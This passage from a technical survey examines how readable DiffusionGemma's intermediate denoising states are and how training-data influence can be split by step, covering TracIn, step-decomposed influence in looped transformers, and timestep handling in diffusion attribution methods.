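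Evidence is mixed on whether attention stays stable during denoising. *Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026) finds that attention in the final layer stays stable across steps, but it averages over all heads. *DAWN* (2026) finds that in LLaDA, the tokens that attract unusually high attention, mostly punctuation and special tokens, change as denoising proceeds. Both findings can be true if attention changes only in some heads or layers.

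### How readable is DiffusionGemma?

DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, starts from random tokens instead of blanks. It works on a *canvas* of 256 tokens and can revise any of them, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*. After each step, it keeps the tokens it is confident about and replaces the others with new random ones. It chooses again at each step, so no position is final until the end. With up to 48 steps per canvas, each component has up to 48 × 256 = 12,288 combinations of step and position.

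The model also passes on more than text. If $\ell_t$ holds its word scores at step $t$, $\tau_t$ is a temperature that sharpens them, and $W_E$ contains the word vectors, the next step receives

$$S_t = \text{softmax}(\ell_t/\tau_t)\,W_E$$

If a position has a 70% chance of "Lima" and a 30% chance of "Cusco", its row of $S_t$ is 0.7 times the vector for "Lima" plus 0.3 times the vector for "Cusco". The model can therefore carry several options forward while the canvas shows only one word.

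Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ask in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* whether people can read what the model passes between steps. They first estimate the longest chain of computation that contains no readable state. This chain is up to 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if $S_t$ is unreadable, but 1.1 times as long if it is readable.

To find out which figure applies, they kept only the most probable words in $S_t$ at every step of the run and spread the remaining probability evenly over all other words. Keeping eight words per position, or every word with a probability above 3%, was enough to match the original model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests. Because these scores are averages, some individual problems could still depend on less likely words.

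They then examined the retained words on 800 user prompts. With the 3% threshold, over 85% of the words were guesses at the final text, even at the first steps. A word counted as a guess if it matched the final token at the same position or up to ten positions away, or was one of the 50 words most similar to such a token. This allows up to 1,071 different tokens per position, and common words such as "the" will often match a nearby token by chance. The result supports the view that the states are mostly readable, but 85% is probably too high.

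These readings come from the end of a step, where the model has already computed word scores. Engels and colleagues struggled to get the logit lens to work on the layers in between. They leave the reason open and suggest trying the tuned lens. One possible explanation comes from MDLM, whose output layer adjusts activations to the noise level. Without this adjustment, a logit lens agreed with the finished text at no more than about 8% of positions, compared with 87% with it. We don't know whether DiffusionGemma's lens lacks something similar.

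### Observed sequences and untested causes

Engels and colleagues also watched individual answers develop. When they asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, and the final answer had 50 tokens. When they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning, the model's first choice was 9 at step 4. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8.

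In another case, they asked the model to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, completed later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". They describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms but report no intervention, so the model might have computed those terms without using the visible digit. Changing the 3 to another digit at an intermediate step would test this if the researcher also changed $S_t$, which could otherwise carry the original digit forward.

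They propose activation patching across denoising steps to study such cases. A researcher could patch the activations at one step and position, run the later steps, and compare the final text with that of an unpatched run. Using the same random numbers in both runs would prevent chance differences from being mistaken for effects of the patch. In DiffusionGemma, any influence on later steps has to pass through the canvas or $S_t$, so recording both would show how the change travelled.

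Choosing matching positions is harder. At step 3 of the square-number example, DiffusionGemma gave similar probabilities to a one-digit and a two-digit answer. When it chose one digit, the following words moved one position earlier. Copying an activation from position 20 before the move to position 20 afterwards could therefore insert information about a different word. Matching positions by the word they are about to hold, and by the probability the model assigns to that word, would be safer.

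Engels and colleagues also conjecture that some components specialise in early steps and others in late ones. Testing this would require ablating a component early in some runs and late in others, and comparing positions at a similar stage of completion. Otherwise, a component that works only on unsettled positions would appear to specialise in early steps.

Later work addresses parts of these questions. Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found that probes can read the progress of denoising from the residual stream of diffusion language models. Steering along the corresponding directions changes the models' confidence predictably, so components have access to a signal that could make them behave differently at different steps, though this doesn't show that any of them specialise. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) identifies heads that attend to distant text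 and finds that removing them harms the use of distant context more than removing heads that attend to nearby text. But it selects heads by their average over all steps, so it could easily miss a head that attends to distant text only at the start.

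## Tracing the influence of training data to particular steps

The interventions described so far change a model after training. Researchers can also study which training examples gave the model its behaviour. In a network that reuses its weights, a training example may influence some steps more than others.

### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates how much training on one example $z$ lowered the model's loss (its prediction error) on another example $z'$. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) set out the derivation in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, training on $z$ changes the weights $w$ by $-\eta\nabla\ell(w;z)$. A small change in the weights alters the loss on $z'$ by roughly that change times the gradient $\nabla\ell(w;z')$. The loss on $z'$ therefore falls by about $\eta$ times the dot product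 of the two gradients. TracIn adds this up over $K$ checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla\ell(w_k;z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_k;z')$$

Each gradient has one number per weight. If a model with two weights has gradients $(2, 1)$ for $z$ and $(3, -1)$ for $z'$, their dot product is 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about 0.5. A negative score means that training on $z$ raised the loss on $z'$. An example's score with itself, called its *self-influence*, is the squared length of its gradient times the learning rate, summed over checkpoints. Researchers use it as a rough measure of memorisation.

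### Splitting the score by loop

In a looped transformer, a change to one weight acts at every loop. To separate these effects, we can treat each loop as having its own copy of the weights, as in the unrolled graph. For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, and each loop multiplies it by $w$. After three loops the state is $w^3$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $3w^2$. With separate copies, the state is $w_1w_2w_3$. Its derivative with respect to each copy is $w^2$ when all three copies equal $w$, and the three derivatives sum to $3w^2$.

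The chain rule gives the same result for any repeated block. If $\phi_t(z')$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to loop $t$'s copy of the weights, then

$$\nabla\ell(w;z') = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_t(z')$$

Each $\phi_t$ includes everything that later loops do with the change, so it measures a total effect, but only for very small changes.

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, use this sum to split the TracIn score. Their method, *Step-Decomposed Influence* (SDI), gives loop $t$ the score

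$$I_t(z,z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\nabla\ell(w_k;z)\cdot\phi_t(w_k;z')$$

The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so the step scores add up exactly to the TracIn score for the looped weights:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t(z,z') = \text{TracIn}(z,z')$$

$I_t$ estimates how much the loss on $z'$ would fall if the update from $z$ changed only loop $t$'s copy of the weights, although real training changes all the copies together.

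The training example also passes through the loops, so its gradient can be split too. This gives a matrix with a row for each loop $s$ of the training example and a column for each loop $t$ of the test example:

$$I_{s,t}(z,z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\phi_s(w_k;z)\cdot\phi_t(w_k;z')$$

Summing a column over all rows gives back $I_t$.

### When step scores cancel

Take a block with two weights and three loops, a single checkpoint, and a learning rate of 1. Suppose the training example's gradients at the three loops are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the test example's are $(2,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-2,-1)$. The matrix is then:

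| | Test loop 1 | Test loop 2 | Test loop 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loop 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Training loop 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Training loop 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

The TracIn score is 0 because the SDI scores of 6, 0 and −6 cancel, as in the halving example. Splitting only one side can also hide large contributions, since the entries for training loop 3 are the largest in the table but sum to 0.

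The zero is still a correct estimate of the net effect. A small update from this training example would leave the test loss unchanged, because it would improve how the model uses the weights at loop 1 and worsen it equally at loop 3. But the zero does not mean that the two examples have nothing in common.

Kaissis and colleagues give such cancellation as a reason for using SDI, but they report no pair of examples with a TracIn score near zero and large step scores of opposite sign. One could measure how common cancellation is by comparing the sum of the absolute step scores with the absolute value of the sum of the signed scores. These would be equal without cancellation, but in the table they are 12 and 0. The Sudoku experiment described below computes step scores for 512 training and 512 test puzzles, which would be enough for this comparison.

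### Making the calculation affordable

Storing a full gradient for every example, loop and checkpoint takes too much memory. Kaissis and colleagues compress the gradients during the backward pass with a *sketch*, which gives each number a random sign and adds it to one of $m$ totals chosen at random. Dot products between sketches equal those between the full gradients on average. For weight matrices, a related method computes the sketch from the layer's inputs and error signals without forming the full gradient.

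With $m = 2{,}048$ for each weight matrix or vector, the relative error for a 135-million-parameter model with 32 loops was 3.9% for SDI scores and 2.2% for TracIn scores. The largest batch that fit on one graphics card grew from 4 examples to 40.

These errors are averages over all pairs in a batch, and the relative error can be much larger for pairs with small scores. The researchers' bound limits the standard error of one dot product to about 5.4% of the product of the two gradients' lengths, so the error could be larger than the score if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. This matters for detecting cancellation, where the total is near zero by definition.

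### A parity model with four states

In the first experiment, a one-layer looped transformer with input injection computes whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. It runs for as many loops as the string has bits. Kaissis and colleagues trained it on strings of up to about 20 bits, and it was correct on every 40-bit test string.

They computed SDI for the 40-bit string 0101... and summed the scores over 512 training examples. The total rose and fell with a period of four loops. The model's preference for the right answer had the same period but lagged the total by one loop. The state at the answer position also nearly repeated every four loops, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When they grouped the states into four clusters, the state moved through the clusters in an almost fixed cycle.

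To test this account, they replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigns an answer to each cluster. The table gave the correct answer for all new alternating strings, including strings longer than those in training, and for about 93% of the ordinary 40-bit test strings.

The alternating string may explain why there are four states. The running parity of 0, 1, 0, 1 is 0, 1, 1, 0, and then the pattern repeats. Any model that handled one bit per loop would show a period of four on this input, even though parity needs only two states. A string of 1s would be a useful check, because it would give a period of two. The perfect score on alternating strings is weak evidence, because the parity of such a string depends only on its first bit and its length. The 93% accuracy on ordinary strings is more convincing, since guessing would give 50%.

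The researchers noticed the pattern through SDI, but the model's preference for the right answer showed the same period and takes much less computation to measure. They did not test whether moving the state to another cluster changes the answer.

### Sudoku

The second model solves Sudoku puzzles with a single repeated layer and no input injection. Kaissis and colleagues trained it with 32 loops on average, using the easiest 80% of 10,000 puzzles, and tested it on the rest, which had 46 to 50 blank cells. Harder puzzles needed more loops. Accuracy stops improving at about 64 loops according to the paper's text, but at about 32 according to the figure caption, which describes a plateau beyond that point. The caption is more plausible because 64 was the largest number of loops tested, so a plateau starting there would not have been visible.

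For each test puzzle, they added up the absolute SDI scores of 512 training puzzles at each loop. This total, which they call SDI energy, falls during the run, and it falls more slowly for harder test puzzles. The next table shows the share of SDI energy in the second half of a 32-loop run.

| Test puzzles | From easy training puzzles | From hard training puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 46–47 blanks | 24.0% | 24.9% |
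| 49–50 blanks | 24.3% | 25.3% |

Both differences are in the direction the researchers describe, but they are tiny. Harder test puzzles have at most 0.4 percentage points more of their influence in the second half. The energy curves use a logarithmic scale, which makes small differences late in the run easier to see. SDI energy therefore only weakly supports the idea that hard puzzles depend on training data at later loops, although the accuracy results clearly show that they need those loops.

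Hard training puzzles also had about twice the self-influence of easy ones, which the researchers interpret as more memorisation. Puzzles with high self-influence also tended to have large scores with test puzzles (correlation 0.919). But self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, and a longer gradient makes every dot product larger, so both results could simply mean that hard puzzles produce larger gradients.

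### Does a chat model count its loops?

The third model is a 328-million-parameter chat model with two ordinary layers, a four-layer block that loops, and two more ordinary layers. During training, the block looped four times on average, and backpropagation covered at most the last four loops. That cut-off would give earlier loops an influence of exactly zero, so Kaissis and colleagues recomputed the gradients through all loops. They measured the influence of GSM8K training problems on GSM8K test problems, running the block for 2 to 16 loops.

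The influence grew almost exponentially towards the end of the run, and the last loop usually accounted for at least half of it, however many loops the model ran. The researchers suggest that the model keeps a loop counter in its state and "knows what the four last loop steps are". They also point out that its accuracy on GSM8K stops improving after four loops.

A simpler explanation is that the gradient shrinks by a constant factor each time it passes back through a loop. If the factor is one half and the gradients at different loops point in similar directions, the last loop gets about half the influence, the one before it a quarter, and so on:

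| Loops in the run | Share of the last loop | Share of the last four loops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 100% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 94.1% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 93.8% |

This reproduces the main result without a counter. The backward pass starts at the output, so the last loops have the largest gradients wherever the run stops. Similarly, in the halving example, a contribution at the last step counts in full and each earlier one counts half as much as the one after it.

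The counter hypothesis also doesn't easily explain how the model could distinguish the last loops from earlier ones. As in Huginn, loop 8 is identical in runs of 8 and 16 loops that start from the same state. Yet its share of the influence would be about 50% in the 8-loop run and 0.2% in the 16-loop run. A counter in the state could record how many loops have passed, but it can't explain this difference. If the model treated the last four loops specially, influence should also jump at the fourth loop from the end, but the measured growth is smooth.

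The accuracy plateau could also arise without a counter, either because the state has nearly settled or because the model trained mostly on short runs.

Researchers could test the simpler explanation by measuring the ratio of gradient lengths at neighbouring loops and checking whether it depends on the length of the run. The factor of one half is specific to this model. In the Sudoku model, influence is largest in the early loops.

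### Timestep bias in diffusion models

Splitting influence by step means something different in diffusion models, because training handles one noise level at a time and never backpropagates through a whole denoising run. An influence score for $t = 900$ therefore measures how a training example affects the network's predictions at that noise level, but not how that effect carries through later steps to the finished image.

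Xie and colleagues applied TracIn to diffusion models in 2024 and found that the scores depended heavily on chance. Training uses each image at a random timestep, and some timesteps produce much larger gradients than others, so an image that happened to get one of those timesteps could appear influential for almost any test image. In a model trained on 10,000 paintings, the largest gradients came at noisy timesteps, but in other models they came at different ones.

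One demonstration of the problem used 500 training images whose scores for a random test image were near zero. Recomputing the scores at the timestep where each training image's gradient was largest raised the images by an average of 4,287 places in a ranking by absolute score.

The number is less striking than it looks because images near the bottom of a ranking have little room to fall. If they were the lowest 500, moving them to random ranks would raise them by about 4,750 places on average. The test shows that scores are very sensitive to the timestep, but not that large gradients are the reason. Showing that would require a control in which each image gets another random timestep.

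*Diffusion-ReTrac* divides each gradient by its length before taking the dot product, so that only the gradient's direction counts. In the top-ten lists for 16 different faces, 96% of the images were distinct, compared with 31% under the original method. The same few images therefore no longer dominate every list, but a random ranking would also produce almost entirely distinct lists.

A second test, with a known answer, used a model trained on 5,000 photos of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. Among the 200 training images with the highest scores for each of 16 aeroplanes, 84% were aeroplanes with the original method and 95% with normalised gradients, compared with 96% for random choice. The original method therefore did worse than chance on aeroplanes, and normalisation removed that bias but did no better than chance. Both methods traced zeros back to zeros, which is a much harder test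 because zeros are only 4% of the training set.

Normalisation also discards useful information, since an unusual image can itself produce a large gradient. Xie and colleagues tried removing only the part of the gradient's magnitude due to the timestep, but found no convincing improvement.

### How newer methods handle timesteps

Many later methods normalise in some form. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) scales the gradient at each timestep to length 1, so that no timestep dominates the score. It also replaces random noise with a deterministic procedure for turning an image into its noisy versions. However, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) lists two well-known methods that keep gradient sizes, D-TRAK and K-FAC Influence, and a third, DAS, that removes them.

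A more recent change is to use the same noise level and random noise for the generated image and every training image. Otherwise, two gradients may differ because of the noise rather than the images. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) makes the related point that attribution scores are averages over random timesteps and noise, so reducing the randomness gives more stable rankings.

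Liu and colleagues measured the effect of both choices on their method, TID. They scored it by removing the training images it ranked highest and retraining, a test described below. Restoring gradient sizes lowered the score from 0.835 to 0.783, and using separate noise for each image lowered it to 0.758. The standard error of TID's score is 0.027, so both differences are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain.

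Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, avoid gradient dot products. Their method, MUCS, fine-tunes a copy of the model to unlearn the generated image, then checks which training images the copy has become worse at denoising. At each of 100 fixed combinations of noise level and noise, it compares the loss before ($L_1$) and after ($L_2$):

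$$\frac{L_2 - L_1}{|L_2| + |L_1|}$$

A rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09. This keeps noise levels with large losses from dominating. MUCS takes its noise levels from the schedule that generated the image and leaves out the last 30%, which mainly affects fine texture. Its scores are therefore little help in identifying which training images supplied that texture.

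For video, Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, normalise the gradients, share the noise, and use a single timestep for all pairs to save computation. Using one timestep avoids differences between timesteps but leaves out the training data's influence at the others. In earlier work by Xie and colleagues, rankings from one fixed timestep had a correlation of only 0.73 with rankings from all 1,000, while 50 evenly spaced timesteps gave more than 0.99. That study didn't share noise between images, so the video method may lose less accuracy by using one timestep.

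Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* that a single score doesn't show when an influence arises. Their method, CADT, runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the condition of interest (such as a style) and once with a neutral one. It records how much the internal activations differ at each timestep and how the direction of that difference changes from one timestep to the next. It then compares the generated image's record with that of each training image.

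Much of the information is in the changes of direction. On a set of small photos, adding direction to strength raised the share of the top five training images that came from the right broad category from 14% to 32%. But CADT's final score is a weighted sum over timesteps, and its terms can be negative, so opposite contributions can still cancel. A researcher can see them only by looking at the terms separately.

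| Method | Same noise for both images? | Treatment of size | Combination over timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TracIn for diffusion, Xie and colleagues | No | Kept | Signed average |
| Diffusion-ReTrac, Xie and colleagues | No | Removed | Signed average |
| Video method, Wu and colleagues | Yes | Removed | One timestep only |
| MUCS, Serrà and colleagues | Yes | Relative to the loss | Signed average, without the last 30% |
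| TID, Liu and colleagues | Yes | Removed | Average of squares |

TID squares the similarity at each noise level before averaging, so positive and negative values can't cancel. As a result, a training image that pushes the model away from the generated image can score as highly as one that pushes the model towards it.

Normalising each step would be harder to justify in a looped model than in a diffusion model. Diffusion training picks each image's timestep at random, so part of the difference in gradient size is due to chance. In a looped model, every example goes through all the loops, and a larger gradient at the last loop means that a change there affects the loss more. Scaling every $\phi_t$ to the same length would hide that difference, and the step scores would no longer sum to the TracIn score. Normalising could still help compare the directions of the gradients.

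### Similar gradients and retraining

The most direct way to measure an example's influence is to train the model again without it and compare the results. TracIn instead approximates the effect of the updates that the example produced in the original training run. The two measures can differ greatly when examples are redundant. If a training set contains two copies of a photo, both get the same high TracIn score, but deleting one may change nothing because the model can learn the same content from the other.

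TracIn's derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with optimisers that rescale each update. Kaissis and colleagues say that with these optimisers, SDI measures the similarity of gradients along the training run and can't by itself establish what removing an example would do.

To test each method, Liu and colleagues removed the 2% of training images with the highest scores for each generated image, trained a new model from scratch, and generated the images again from the same starting noise. After random removals, the new images were nearly identical to the old ones. If a method has found influential images, removing them should change the results much more. In the table, 0.5 means no more change than after random removal, and 1 means the results can be perfectly distinguished from those after random removal.

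| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity (CLIP) | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |

Gradient methods can therefore find images that matter for retraining, and they do this better than choosing images by visual similarity. The test removes large groups of images at once, so it doesn't validate the score of any single image.

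Zhang and colleagues evaluate CADT mostly by checking whether the highest-scoring training images have the right category or style, but an image can match without having influenced the result. They also derive a formula for the effect of leaving out one example, but it only removes that example's record from the comparison and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. They distinguish this from deleting the example and retraining, which they cover in an appendix, and they leave stronger causal tests to future work.

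None of the experiments described here checks whether a method assigns influence to the right *step*. Checking this for SDI would take fairly little compute. A researcher could give each loop its own copy of the weights, apply one small update from a training example to a single copy, and compare the change in test loss with $I_t$. For a diffusion model, a researcher could retrain with a group of images included only at low noise levels. If those images mainly influence layout, and do so at high noise levels, restricting them this way should change the layout about as much as removing them from training altogether.
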